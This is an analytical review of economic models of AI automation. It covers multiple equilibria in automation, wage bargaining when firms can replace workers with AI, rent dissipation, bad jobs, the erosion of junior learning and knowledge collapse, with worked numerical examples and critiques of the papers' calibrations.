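Suppose firms can reorganize only from time to time, because hiring and software projects are slow. If they look only at current profits, where the city ends up depends on the share of firms that start with full teams. In the central case, a city where 60 percent of firms have full teams returns to full staffing, while one at 45 percent moves toward automation. An improvement in AI can start this shift by raising the tipping point above the current share of firms with full teams, and the shift then continues even if AI stops improving.

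Expectations matter once firms look ahead. A firm that keeps its team has to live with that decision until its next chance to reorganize, so it cares how large the market will be in the meantime. If it expects others to automate soon, it may automate while keeping a team is still profitable. Banerjee and Wang work out which starting points allow both full automation and full recovery as self-fulfilling paths. With no costs of switching, they are the values of x between

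x* − m(1 − x*) and x* + mx*, with m = ρ/(r + ρ),

where ρ is the average number of chances to reorganize per year and r is the firms' discount rate. If firms get a chance every two years on average and discount the future at 5 percent a year, m is about 0.91. Any city where between 8 and 99 percent of firms have full teams could then go either way.

A city where every firm still has its team is barely outside this range. If AI could displace 37.6 percent of a team instead of 37.5 percent, the city would be inside it, and every firm might automate simply because it expected the others to.

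Switching costs make it less likely that the same economy could settle in either state. The range of conditions that allows both disappears when the cost of automating and the cost of rebuilding a team together exceed about a third of a firm's annual payroll, or roughly ten months' pay for the workers concerned. Severance, software integration, recruitment and training could plausibly cost that much. Firms would then be slower to follow a wave of automation that they might later have to reverse.

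### Shocks can leave only one path

Frankel and Pauzner, in *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings*, offer one answer to Howitt's question of which equilibrium the economy will reach. In their model, people choose between two sectors, and each sector becomes more productive as more people work in it. Without random shocks to productivity, several equilibria are possible. But if the relative productivity of the sectors drifts at random, and can drift far enough to make either sector the better choice whatever other people do, there is only one equilibrium.

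Applied to automation, the reasoning starts with conditions so favorable to AI that every firm automates regardless of its rivals. If conditions are slightly less favorable, a firm knows they may soon become that favorable, and its rivals will then automate. It may not get another chance to reorganize before then, so it automates now. The same argument applies to firms in slightly worse conditions for AI, and so on. A matching argument starts from conditions in which every firm keeps its team. The two arguments meet at a single boundary, and each firm's best choice depends on which side of it the economy is on. For any given sequence of shocks, the economy follows one path, and a change of mood can't move it to another.

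Banerjee and Wang apply this result by adding a random term to G. The boundary still depends on how many firms have full teams, so history still matters unless firms can reorganize almost continuously. *Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World* (Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner, 2001) shows that fully rational players must then coordinate on the risk-dominant equilibrium.

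In Banerjee and Wang's model, a firm can find the risk-dominant choice by assuming that half the other firms keep full teams. In the central case, this assumption gives a market of 2.496, just below the 2.5 needed to make a full team worth keeping. Automation is therefore risk dominant, but a shift in favor of full teams worth 0.07 percent of payroll would reverse the result.

With the other central values unchanged, automation becomes risk dominant once AI can displace 37.4 percent of a team, but keeping staff remains an equilibrium until 39.2 percent. Between those two figures, firms that reorganize quickly will automate even though they would all earn more if they all kept their teams. Better AI can therefore end a high-employment equilibrium in practice before it makes a full team unprofitable. A temporary subsidy wouldn't prevent this, because the firms would return to automation when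 it ended.

The assumption about extremes is harder to accept for AI than for ordinary business conditions. It requires that conditions can swing back far enough for every firm to want a full team even if all its rivals have automated. AI is unlikely to get worse. Local demand rises and falls, but it would have to rise enough to outweigh any improvement in AI in the meantime.

### A narrow window

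Banerjee and Wang describe their numbers as an illustration, and present three sets of them:

| Scenario | Market size relative to payroll | μ | κ | Share of team displaced at which both equilibria exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low feedback | 2.43 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 18.7–19.4% |
| Central | 2.61 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 35.9–39.2% |
| High feedback | 3.15 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 55.1–63.0% |

The three ranges don't overlap, so no displacement share produces two equilibria in more than one scenario. Each range is narrow because the feedback is weak. In the central case, when all other firms automate, the advantage of a full team falls by only about 9 cents for each dollar of payroll a firm could save. The other firms' layoffs can therefore change a firm's decision only if it was already close to indifferent.

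Wage flexibility narrows the central range further. If a 10 percent fall in employment lowers wages by about 1 percent, the range starts at 37.2 percent instead of 35.9 percent. If wages fall by about 1.5 percent, it starts at 37.9 percent, so the worked example falls outside it.

Market size comes from the 2022 Economic Census, in which professional, scientific and technical firms took in about $2.67 trillion and paid their employees $1.02 trillion. The least certain number is κ, which measures how much more a firm earns from AI with a full team than from AI without one. Banerjee and Wang have no data on this difference and choose plausible values with economy-wide profit margins in mind. When AI can displace 37.5 percent of a team, both equilibria exist only if κ is between about 0.144 and 0.157. Every firm would automate if κ were 0.08, and none would if it were 0.20.

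Another problem with μ is that it comes from estimates of how many local jobs each new job supports. Many of those jobs are in places like shops and restaurants, while accountants and advertising agencies sell largely to other businesses. The model requires workers' spending to reach the same firms that are deciding whether to automate. If only 10 percent of wages reached those firms, the central range would shrink to 38.6 to 39.2 percent.

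Quick re-employment can rule out the automated state. In the worked example, this happens if displaced workers soon recover more than 52 percent of their lost earnings in other local jobs. Jobs in another city don't help, because the workers take their spending with them.

The firms in the example are also identical. Banerjee and Wang show that when firms differ, there can be several outcomes only if enough of them are close to indifferent at the same time. With the central numbers, only one outcome remains if the cost of keeping a team varies evenly across firms over a range wider than about 3.4 percent of payroll. Real firms almost certainly differ by more than that.

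Even then, the feedback can make layoffs worse. If costs vary evenly over a range of 10 percent of payroll, a shock that would by itself lead 10 percent of firms to automate eventually leads about 15 percent to do so. The model seems more realistic as a description of this effect than of a whole city switching from one state to the other.

The danger is greater if some firms automate for reasons unrelated to weak demand. Banerjee and Wang distinguish defensive automation, which firms adopt to save on payroll when the market is small, from offensive automation, which earns at least as much from each new customer as a full team would. Offensive firms automate however large the market is, and their layoffs shrink it for everyone else. In the worked example, if offensive firms make up more than 48 percent of all firms, the defensive firms automate too, although they would have kept their teams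 in a larger market. This can happen without a second equilibrium if AI is clearly better than people in about half of the economy and slightly worse in the rest.

### A richer second state

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, also describes an economy that could settle in either of two states, but the state with more AI is better. In the latest version (July 2026), workers own nothing and spend everything they earn, while capital owners save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Banerjee and Wang treat owners' income as lost to the local market, whereas in Caballero's economy interest rates adjust so that owners' savings fund investment.

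Ordinary capital earns less as it accumulates, because each machine has fewer workers to go with it. AI capital, such as a data center, does workers' tasks and so provides more labor for the other machines. The return on capital therefore stays flat while firms deploy AI. It starts falling again when AI reaches a limit, such as a shortage of power or data. Meanwhile the return that owners require in a steady state, R, falls as their wealth W grows:

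R = i/(1 + θW),

where i is the return they would require if they had almost no wealth, and θ measures how strongly they want to hold wealth for its own sake.

Suppose capital earns 5 percent a year, after depreciation, throughout the deployment of AI. Owners require 6 percent when deployment starts, but by the end they are rich enough to require only 3. A poor economy stops accumulating capital before it deploys any AI, because 5 percent is less than owners require. In an economy that already has plenty of AI capital, 5 percent is more than they require, so they keep investing until diminishing returns push the return down to the required level, somewhere below 3 percent. Both states can last, and between them is an unstable tipping point where owners require exactly 5 percent. If θ were zero, the required return would never fall and there would normally be only one steady state.

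Wages are higher in the high-capital state, although workers' share of income is lower. Wages depend on the amount of conventional capital per unit of labor, whether a person or an AI system supplies that labor. In an example where workers initially receive two-thirds of income, AI doubles the total supply of labor and conventional capital per unit of labor rises by 20 percent. Wages then rise by about 6 percent, while output more than doubles. Workers' share of income falls from 67 percent to 33 percent, and the owners' income more than quadruples.

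In Caballero's model, both workers and owners have more to spend in the high-capital state. An economy stuck in the low-capital state therefore has too little AI, and a policy that kept it there to protect workers would hold down their wages. Banerjee and Wang's city can instead have too much AI. The two models differ partly in what comes with AI. Investment in AI goes together with investment in other equipment that people use in Caballero's economy, whereas automation in Banerjee and Wang's city brings no new equipment for the remaining workers, and firms pay a distant supplier for AI.

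Caballero's result on wages also depends on every worker having a job. The supply of human labor is fixed, all workers are alike, and each earns the same market wage, so nobody spends months unemployed or has to retrain. Even under these assumptions, wages stay flat while AI is being deployed and rise only before and after. A worker who earns 6 percent more in an economy that has doubled in size may well have less economic leverage. This resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, except that Caballero assumes workers own no capital and doesn't model who makes decisions.

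As possible support, Caballero cites evidence that long-term government bond yields fall around major AI releases, and interprets this as investors anticipating a richer economy with lower interest rates. The model predicts low rates in the long run. But expectations of weak consumer spending could also push yields down, so the evidence does little to distinguish Caballero's optimistic account from the more pessimistic ones.

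### From self-fulfilling optimism to a lucky mistake

Caballero has changed the account of how the economy moves from one state to the other. In both the January 2026 version and the May version, shared optimism was enough. If enough investors were optimistic, they bid up the price of capital, high prices encouraged investment, and the investment eventually justified the prices. A loss of confidence could cause an equally self-fulfilling crash.

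By the June 11 version, rational investors in the model could no longer move the economy from the low-capital state to the high-capital state. Prices can jump overnight, but capital takes years to build. In the July version, if the economy starts in the low-capital state, any price high enough to start the boom either eventually leaves owners with nothing to consume or makes sense only if it keeps rising forever. Investors who foresee this won't pay that price. A rational path to the high-capital state exists only once the economy has passed the tipping point. The proof assumes that the model's paths have a certain overall shape, which Caballero checks in a numerical example.

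Investors now have to be wrong for a while. They begin by believing that AI capital will earn an extra return of x₀, which it never does, and they become less optimistic as the evidence comes in. After t years, they still expect an extra return of

x₀/(1 + ht),

where h measures how quickly they learn at the start. If h is 0.25, their expectations halve in four years. By then, they may have built enough capital to pass the tipping point. If so, valuations fall but the economy continues to the high-capital state. If investors learn too quickly, the boom collapses and the economy drifts back to where it began. The current abstract accordingly makes the outcome depend on both the size of the optimism and how long it lasts.

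Under this revision, the low-capital state is no longer a coordination failure in the strict sense, even though everyone might prefer the other state. In the January version, an economy could be stuck there because investors were pessimistic, and a shared change of expectations could move it out, as in game two. In the July version, shared optimism would not help, because the capital that rational investors inherit leaves them only one path. The model still has two stable steady states, but only one equilibrium path starts from the low-capital state.

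In this model, a failed boom costs capital owners money, but wages never fall below their original level. The model has no unemployment or banks, so it leaves out the harm a crash could do to workers through layoffs or a credit crisis.

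## How does a firm's option to replace workers change wage bargaining?

In the layoff trap and in Banerjee and Wang's city, workers lose income mainly because firms dismiss them. But AI can also lower the pay of workers who keep their jobs. An employer that could replace a worker with AI has less to lose if wage talks break down, so it can offer lower pay.

### Sharing a smaller surplus

Economists often model wage talks with Nash bargaining. Each side gets the equivalent of its outside option, and the two sides then divide whatever is left, which is called the surplus. If a job produces Y, the wage is

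w = b + β(Y − b − f),

where b is the worker's outside option, f is the firm's, and β is the worker's bargaining power.

Suppose a job produces 100, the worker could get 40 elsewhere, and the firm would get nothing without the worker. The surplus is 60. If the two sides split it equally, the worker earns 40 + 30 = 70. The wage falls if AI could earn the firm 30 without the worker, and it falls again if other firms also automate and leave the worker with fewer places to go:

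| | Worker's outside option | Firm's outside option | Surplus | Wage | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| This firm could use AI | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Other firms automate too | 20 | 30 | 50 | 45 | 55 |

The worker keeps the job and the same bargaining power throughout, yet the wage falls by more than a third.

The firm replaces the worker once AI would earn it more than the job's output minus the worker's outside option, which is what the worker could get elsewhere. For a job that produces 100, that threshold is 60 if the outside option is 40, and 80 if it is only 20. Automation at other firms lowers the outside option, which makes this job safer because the worker will accept less to keep it. Employment can therefore stay high while workers lose leverage.

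The wage could also have fallen to 55 without AI if the worker had lost bargaining power. With a quarter of the original surplus instead of half, the worker would earn 40 + 15 = 55, but could get back to 70 by regaining an equal share, perhaps through a union. Once AI could earn the firm 30, the worker would need the entire remaining surplus to get back to 70, and no amount of bargaining power could raise the wage further.

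Nash bargaining may exaggerate the effect of a weak threat. At a wage of 70, the firm earns 30, the same as it would earn with AI, so it would gain nothing by replacing the worker. In some other bargaining models, AI affects the wage only if it would earn the firm more than 30.

### When AI learns from the people it replaces

Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, put this kind of bargaining into a model of a whole labor market, in which unemployed people need time to find work. The working paper comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Its AI improves by learning from people who use it in their jobs, and its capability grows at the rate

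μH − δ,

where H is the share of people in work, μ is how fast AI learns from them, and δ is how fast errors degrade it.

A firm occasionally gets a chance to replace a worker with AI, and these chances come more often as AI becomes more capable. When one comes, the firm and the worker renegotiate. If AI alone is worth more to the firm than the joint surplus from continuing the job, the firm replaces the worker. Otherwise the worker stays and accepts a lower wage, as in the example where AI cut the wage from 70 to 55. New recruits know that the firm expects to gain from future threats to replace them, so they bargain for a share of that gain in their starting pay, which partly makes up for the later wage cuts.

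The economy can settle into one of three steady states:

- **No AI.** AI degrades faster than it learns and fades away, and employment returns to its old level.
- **Some AI.** Firms replace workers whenever they get the chance. Employment falls until AI learns only just fast enough to make up for its errors, which happens when H = δ/μ.
- **Unbounded AI.** Firms use the threat of replacement to lower wages but keep their workers. AI goes on learning from them, and productivity keeps growing.

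The states with some AI and unbounded AI can both be possible in the same economy. In a version of the model where the unemployed find jobs at a fixed rate, a job that the firm intends to keep has a joint surplus of

s = (1 − b)/(r + σ + α(1 − θ) − g),

measured in years of a worker's output. Here b is what an unemployed person gets, as a fraction of a worker's output, r is the discount rate, σ is the rate at which jobs end for reasons other than AI, α is the rate at which unemployed people find work, θ is the firm's bargaining power, and g is productivity growth. Both states exist if the value of AI alone lies between s without growth and s with the growth that a fully employed workforce would generate.

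When a fast-growth state and a no-growth state are both possible, firms' expectations can decide which one occurs. If firms expect fast growth, they find jobs worth keeping, AI has many people to learn from, and growth follows. If they expect no growth, they replace workers and AI eventually stops improving. Wang and Wong call this a coordination failure, and in this case it is one in the strict sense.

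With the American numbers, however, both states exist only if workers have almost no bargaining power. AI alone is worth 1.95 years of output. If firms and workers split the surplus equally, s is 0.31 without growth and 0.33 with it, both well below 1.95, so firms always replace workers. If firms take 95 percent of the surplus, s is 1.50 without growth but 2.23 with it, so both states become possible. A worker who can expect only 5 percent of the surplus from the next job has a poor outside option, so there is more to gain from continuing the current one. If AI cost much more, replacement would be less attractive, which would also help make the state with unbounded AI possible.

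### Where the 23 percent comes from

In the main calibration, firms and workers split the surplus equally, and only the state with some AI exists. Employment falls by 23 percent, from 95 percent of the workforce to 73 percent, and about half of that decline happens in the first five years. Output per worker rises by 366 percent.

The long-run job loss depends only on δ and μ, because employment ends up at δ/μ, or 0.462/0.632, however many jobs are exposed to AI. Wang and Wong get δ by assuming that AI loses half of its capability every 18 months, by analogy with Moore's law. For μ, they multiply annual working hours by the 30 percent of workers assumed to use AI and by a typical learning rate from machine learning, a setting that controls how much a program adjusts a neural network at each step. There is no obvious reason why that setting should measure how much AI learns from an hour of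 someone's work.

Small changes in these inputs can greatly change the estimated employment loss. The survey behind the 30 percent figure gave a range of 20 to 40 percent. At 40 percent, the same formula gives an employment loss of about 42 percent. At 20 percent, there is no long-run loss because AI degrades faster than it learns.

The calibration has other strange implications. Unemployed people find work in about two months instead of three, but at the long-run replacement rate, the average job lasts less than six months, compared with almost five years before AI. The calibration also sets the cost of replacing a worker at only 0.43 percent of output, based on total business spending on generative AI divided by total sales. That ratio would be low in a year when few firms used AI, even if replacing a worker were expensive.

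Output in the model grows by 7.08 percent per year, which roughly doubles it in ten years. Wang and Wong report that this rate matches a Goldman Sachs forecast, but that forecast was for AI to add 7 percent to global output in total over a decade. The 23 percent figure is therefore better read as a worked example than as a forecast.

In Wang and Wong's model, firms undervalue jobs even when there is only one steady state. Each worker helps train AI that other firms also use, but the employer ignores the benefit to other firms when deciding whether to keep the worker. Wang and Wong propose subsidizing these jobs, although with their parameter values, even a planner who counted that benefit would let firms replace workers in the long run. If AI can improve without learning from workers, this reason for keeping them weakens, and so does the limit on how many jobs firms eliminate.

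### Automating the jobs that pay too well

In these models, a worker can take a pay cut to keep a job, but in practice many workers can't, because a union contract or licensing rule fixes their pay or because the firm pays more to motivate its staff. Economists use the term "rent" for the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere, so the worker who earned 70 and could get 40 elsewhere had a rent of 30.

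Suppose AI could do that worker's job at a cost of 60. If pay is stuck at 70, the firm saves 10 by automating, but the economy loses 20 because it spends 60 on AI to free a worker for a job worth only 40. If the two sides could renegotiate, the firm's outside option would be 100 − 60 = 40, the wage would fall to 50, and the worker would stay. The worker loses income either way, but the economy loses output only if pay is rigid. This loss doesn't depend on lost sales or competition, so even a monopolist would automate too much.

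In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025), Acemoglu and Restrepo look for this pattern in the United States between 1980 and 2016. They divide workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were born in the country. They estimate the share of each group's tasks lost to automation from how much each of 49 industries automated and which groups did its routine work in 1980. They measure automation through industrial robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery.

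With controls for education, sex and changes in industry, each additional 10 percentage points of tasks a group lost was associated with a 20 percent fall in its average wage relative to other groups. To find out how much of this fall was lost rent, Acemoglu and Restrepo compare better- and worse-paid workers within each group. Workers near the bottom probably earn little or no rent, so their losses should reflect only weaker demand for the group's labor. If firms target jobs with high rents, better-paid workers' wages should fall more.

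In a version of the analysis with fewer controls, each additional 10 percentage points of tasks lost was associated with a wage fall of about 16 percent in the lower part of a group's wage distribution and 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top, where some jobs may be impossible to automate, losses were about as small as at the bottom. The paper attributes about a fifth of the average wage loss to lost rents. Adjusting for unpleasant working conditions, which can also raise pay, reduces this estimate only modestly.

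A second check uses three signs that a job pays a rent, meaning more than the worker's time is worth elsewhere: it pays more than similar workers earn in other industries or occupations, people who lose it take large pay cuts, and few people quit. The groups most exposed to automation moved out of such jobs faster than other groups. On average, the automated jobs had paid a rent of about 35 percent.

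Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains 52 percent of the growth in wage inequality between groups since 1980. Of that, 10 percentage points come from lost rents and 42 from weaker demand for the groups' labor. MIT's news article about the research, *Study* (Dizikes, 2026), mistakenly attributes a fifth of the entire growth in inequality to lost rents. It also describes firms as using automation to control wages, but the data don't measure managers' motives, and firms that simply automated whatever cost the most would produce the same pattern.

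By one estimate, cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3 percent over 36 years, but the loss of high-rent jobs canceled 60 to 90 percent of that gain. As a simplified example, suppose firms automate jobs that would cost $100 at average pay but cost $135 because of rents. If automation saves 30 percent, the figure Acemoglu and Restrepo use, firms save $40.50. The displaced workers move to jobs with average pay and lose $35, which cancels 86 percent of the saving.

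The result depends heavily on how much automation saves. If it saves 20 percent, the $27 saving would be smaller than the workers' $35 loss, so the economy would be worse off. If it saves 60 percent, the loss would offset only 43 percent of the gain. If AI is much cheaper than earlier machines, the loss may offset a smaller share of the saving, but the workers would still lose $35.

### Good jobs become bad jobs

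A firm can also eliminate a rent while keeping the worker. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) studies jobs in which the employer sees the results but not the effort. Suppose, for illustration, that careful work always produces 100, while careless work produces 100 only 60 percent of the time and otherwise nothing. Careful work costs the worker 30 in effort, and careless work 10. The worker's outside option is worth 10, and the firm can withhold pay after a failure but can't impose a fine.

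The firm must pay the worker 50 for each success to make careful work worthwhile. The worker then gains 20 after the cost of effort, and the firm earns 50. The firm could instead pay a flat wage of 20 and accept careless work, but it would earn only 40.

Now AI lowers the cost of careful work to 28 and of careless work to 4. Because careless work has become so easy, the firm would have to pay 60 for each success to keep the worker careful, which would leave it with 40. It earns more by accepting careless work at a flat wage of 14, which leaves it with 46. Although AI has made both kinds of work easier, the worker's gain falls from 20 to 10 and the firm's profit falls from 50 to 46.

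Fahn and colleagues describe this as a bad job replacing a good one. A firm that foresaw the result would keep AI out if it could. But employers can't easily stop workers from using chatbots, and each worker gains from using one as long as pay stays the same.

A better outside option for the worker can prevent the switch. In the example, the firm keeps the good job if the worker could get more than 16 elsewhere, because it would then have to pay more for careless work too. Outside options depend partly on what other employers offer, so the labor market can have two equilibria. If the worker's outside option is 20 when other firms offer good jobs and 10 when they offer bad ones, each firm does best to offer the same kind of job as the others.

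With these numbers, workers gain 32 and firms earn 40 from good jobs, while workers gain 10 and firms earn 46 from bad ones. The economy as a whole does better with good jobs, but employers have no reason to bring them back. This differs from game two, where both firms preferred the equilibrium in which they kept their staff. In the full model, AI can also eliminate the good-job equilibrium. Under some conditions employment falls too, because firms create fewer jobs when each job earns them less.

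The argument depends on AI making careless work easier to a greater extent than careful work. Fahn and colleagues base this assumption on studies in which AI helped less productive workers the most. They don't test whether firms have redesigned jobs in response. If AI instead helped more with careful work, firms could pay smaller bonuses and sustain good jobs more easily.

### Did technology weaken workers, or did policy?

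In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, blame employers' power rather than technology for American workers' losses after 1979. They argue that workers lost ground because unions declined, the federal minimum wage lost value and policymakers tolerated high unemployment.

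The historical evidence against the idea that new technology generally causes unemployment is strong. Across American business cycles since the Second World War, faster productivity growth has coincided with lower unemployment. In the late 1990s, the internet spread quickly while unemployment was low and most workers got healthy raises. Shifts between occupations have also declined, from about 13 percent of employment in the 1940s to about 6 percent per decade between 2000 and 2015.

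Bivens and Zipperer accept that powerful employers can use technology to take more from workers. For example, trucking companies first installed monitoring devices to check that drivers rested. Employers now use them to avoid paying for time when the truck isn't moving, though the same records could prove that a driver spent hours waiting at a port. Bivens and Zipperer argue that drivers don't get paid for that time because deregulation and the decline of unions left them too weak to demand it.

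Monitoring could also eliminate rents, through a different mechanism from the one Fahn and colleagues describe. Firms sometimes pay a premium so that workers will fear losing their jobs and work hard. If technology makes it easier to catch people who slack off, firms have less reason to pay that premium. AI could therefore put good jobs at risk by making effort either harder to reward or easier to monitor.

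The two accounts do conflict over the past. Bivens and Zipperer call the direct evidence that technology shifted demand for workers "extremely thin", whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute about half of the growth in inequality between groups to automation. But Bivens and Zipperer argue mainly against the older theory that computers made graduates more valuable. They also cite slow productivity growth as a sign that technology was not transforming work. Slow productivity growth is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Restrepo, who find that automation changed wages a lot while barely raising productivity.

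Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates are consistent with policy having a large effect, since automation doesn't explain the other 48 percent of the growth in inequality. Their model takes rents as fixed until a firm automates the job, so it can't measure what workers lost when weaker unions or labor laws reduced those rents directly. Many of the groups that lost routine tasks may also have lost union protection, which would make the two effects hard to separate. The controls for manufacturing, education and sex reduce that problem but may not remove it.

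The risks from stronger unions also differ between the accounts. If a union wins higher pay but leaves the firm free to automate, the higher pay makes automation more attractive. A union that also bargains over technology can avoid this, and Bivens and Zipperer imagine the Teamsters of the 1950s doing so by rejecting the trucking devices.

Better outside options for workers have mixed effects too. In Fahn and colleagues' model, they help preserve good jobs. In the Nash example, raising the worker's outside option from 20 to 40 lifts the wage from 45 to 55, but it also lowers the threshold at which the firm replaces the worker.

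For most workers so far, the technology and policy explanations can both be true. Technology improves the firm's outside option, while policy affects the worker's outside option and share of the surplus. But the firm won't pay a worker more than the job's output minus what it could earn by using AI instead. If the job produces 100 with the worker and AI could earn the firm 90 without them, even a union that captured the whole surplus couldn't get a wage above 10.

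The Economic Policy Institute (2026) still described its alarm about AI as fairly low in notes on a May 2026 webinar with both economists. It proposed redistributing ownership if AI does devalue labor.

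## Can delegating work and decisions to AI destroy the ability to take them back?

A firm that uses AI bargains with both its workers and its AI supplier. The less it could earn with people alone, the more the supplier can charge. Suppose a firm earns 100 with AI and could still earn 60 by giving the work back to its staff. If it splits the extra 40 equally with a single supplier, it pays 20 for the AI. If its staff have forgotten how to do the work and it could earn only 20 without AI, the extra is 80 and it pays 40. Competition between suppliers would hold the price down, but it wouldn't restore the staff's skills. Workers lose leverage too, because a threat to withhold work they can no longer do carries little weight.

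### Junior work as training

Senior lawyers learned their trade partly by reviewing contracts as juniors, which AI can now do. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues build a model around this kind of career in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (2026). People start as workers, learn from the tasks they do, and eventually become managers, who create new tasks. A worker's skill grows at the rate

φ = δ(f − τ),

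where f is the number of tasks, τ is the number that AI does, and δ measures how much each remaining task teaches. Firms use AI in place of workers on existing tasks, but managers also use it to create new ones.

No firm considers how its choices affect learning, because skills are useful across the whole industry and each firm is too small to change how fast the workforce learns. A junior can't solve the problem by offering to work for less, because one person's pay cut won't change what a firm with many workers automates. The result therefore depends on many firms drawing on the same pool of workers. An employer that hired everyone in an occupation would have a reason to protect the training of its future managers.

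In a simplified version of the model, two conditions determine the steady states. If a is the number of automated tasks, relative to the most tasks that managers could sustain, then

a = 1 − φ/φ̄ and a = (1/ε̄) ln(1 − φ/χ) − ln q̄.

Here φ̄ is the economy's capacity for learning, χ is the rate at which beginners replace people who leave, q̄ is a scaled price of AI, and ε̄ measures how quickly AI's advantage fades from one task to the next. The first equation describes how automation leaves less to learn from, and the second describes how much firms automate. When workers learn quickly, firms have to pay managers much more than workers to get anyone to stop learning and become a manager. Worker wages are then relatively low, so firms automate less.

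If φ̄ is greater than χ, any steady states come in pairs. For illustration, let χ be 2.5 percent a year, φ̄ 5 percent, ε̄ 4 and ln q̄ −0.95, with the returns to scale that Afrouzi and colleagues use in their own example. The same economy then has two steady states:

| | High learning | Low learning |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in a worker's skill | 1.7% a year | 0.6% a year |
| Share of tasks automated | 88% | 97% |
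| Worker wage per unit of skill | 100 | 126 |
| Manager pay per unit of skill | 330 | 164 |
| Expected lifetime earnings of a new worker | 100 | 50 |
| Output after AI costs | 100 | 95 |
| Profits | 100 | 128 |

Worker wages are higher in the low-learning state because workers are scarce. People have little reason to stay in jobs that teach them nothing, so they become managers early. The high wage encourages firms to automate more, which keeps learning low. Wages therefore reinforce this trap, whereas in the layoff trap falling wages slowed automation. High junior wages also make this economy look healthier than it is.

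In the paper's numerical version of the full model, if AI becomes about 5 percent cheaper, skill growth rises to 2.0 percent in the high-learning state and falls to zero in the low-learning state, where firms now automate everything. Skilled managers in the high-learning state use the cheaper AI to create enough new tasks to make up for those it takes over, but managers in the low-learning state have learned too little to do this.

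Afrouzi and colleagues describe the low-learning state as a loss to the whole economy, and in their numerical example profits are nearly the same in both states. But in the simplified version, profits (output minus labor income) are always higher when learning is low. As with Fahn and colleagues' bad jobs, employers would then have no reason to start moving the economy out of that state, even though workers would gain more than owners lost.

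The model also leaves Howitt's question open, because its theorems compare steady states without showing which one an economy will reach or whether new expectations could move it to another. If φ̄ is below χ, sufficiently cheap AI leaves full automation as the only steady state, so better coordination wouldn't help. The model uses chosen parameter values, and later work would have to measure how close real economies are to the trap. It also assumes that people learn only from tasks they do themselves, which rules out AI that teaches.

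### Less experience without a market failure

Automating junior work can lower output even when markets work perfectly. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models people who work for two periods and choose between a career that requires junior work before senior work and one that requires no experience.

Suppose the first career pays 0.4 per unit of skill in junior work and 0.6 in senior work. AI that does junior work at a cost of 0.36 lowers junior pay to 0.36 and raises senior pay to about 0.64. Total pay hardly changes, but more of it comes later. With an interest rate of 50 percent between the two periods, the career's present value falls from 0.80 to 0.79, and some people choose the other career. Output falls because they produce less over their lives there than they would have in the first career.

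If AI did junior work for 0.2, senior pay would rise to 0.95 and the career's present value to about 0.83, so the career would attract more people. The danger in this model therefore comes from AI that is only slightly cheaper than a junior.

The model has only one steady state, and the outcome is efficient, meaning nobody can gain without someone else losing. People who are already senior when AI arrives get the higher senior pay without having earned the lower junior pay. A policy that prevented the fall in output would hurt some workers, so this is not a coordination failure even in the loose sense.

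Asriyan and colleagues test the mechanism on American robot data. Industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks lost more jobs, their workforces aged, and pay rose more steeply with age. That steeper rise is hard to reconcile with Afrouzi and colleagues' low-learning state, where experience should raise pay less. But AI may affect law offices differently from the way robots affected factories.

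### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

Learning can also collapse when no firms are involved. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study people who need both general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation. A doctor, for example, needs to know what is wrong with a patient, but that is useless without knowing how diseases work. Effort produces both kinds of knowledge, but each person adds too little to general knowledge to affect their own results, so they make an effort only to learn about their own situation. AI that gives good advice about individual situations reduces that effort, so people also add less to general knowledge.

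General knowledge also goes out of date. If X is its precision, then in the next period

1/X′ = 1/(X + λE) + Σ²,

where E is everyone's effort, λ is how much that effort teaches the community, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. When X is small, keeping it steady takes effort proportional to X². The effort people actually make is proportional to X^(ε/2), where ε is the percentage by which effort rises when its reward rises by 1 percent.

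Whether knowledge recovers after a loss depends on whether ε is above or below 4. Halving X cuts the effort needed to sustain knowledge to a quarter. If ε is 6, actual effort falls to an eighth, so knowledge keeps shrinking. If ε is 2, actual effort falls only by half, so knowledge recovers. When ε is above 4, knowledge eventually disappears if it falls below a tipping point, and more accurate AI raises that tipping point. Once AI is accurate enough, knowledge disappears whatever its starting level. When ε is below 4, there is no such tipping point, but very accurate AI still leaves people worse off in the long run.

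The most beneficial level of accuracy can be close to the collapse threshold. If ε is 6, it approaches 86 percent of that threshold as communities get better at pooling what they know.

The model by Acemoglu and colleagues, like Caballero's July version, has two stable steady states but only one equilibrium path from any starting point. The trap is therefore not a coordination failure in the strict sense, although Acemoglu and colleagues call it one. Optimism wouldn't help, because each person would still rely on others to contribute.

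An elasticity above 4 is a strong assumption, because it means that a 10 percent cut in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than a third. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured this elasticity, and disputes the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension, where some knowledge survives even in the bad state. They also acknowledge AI's part in designing new proteins, which looks like the kind of contribution the basic model leaves out. Robbins adds in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people who could preserve knowledge.

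Some evidence supports the first step of the argument. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. People may be sharing less in public, but that doesn't establish that they know less in total.

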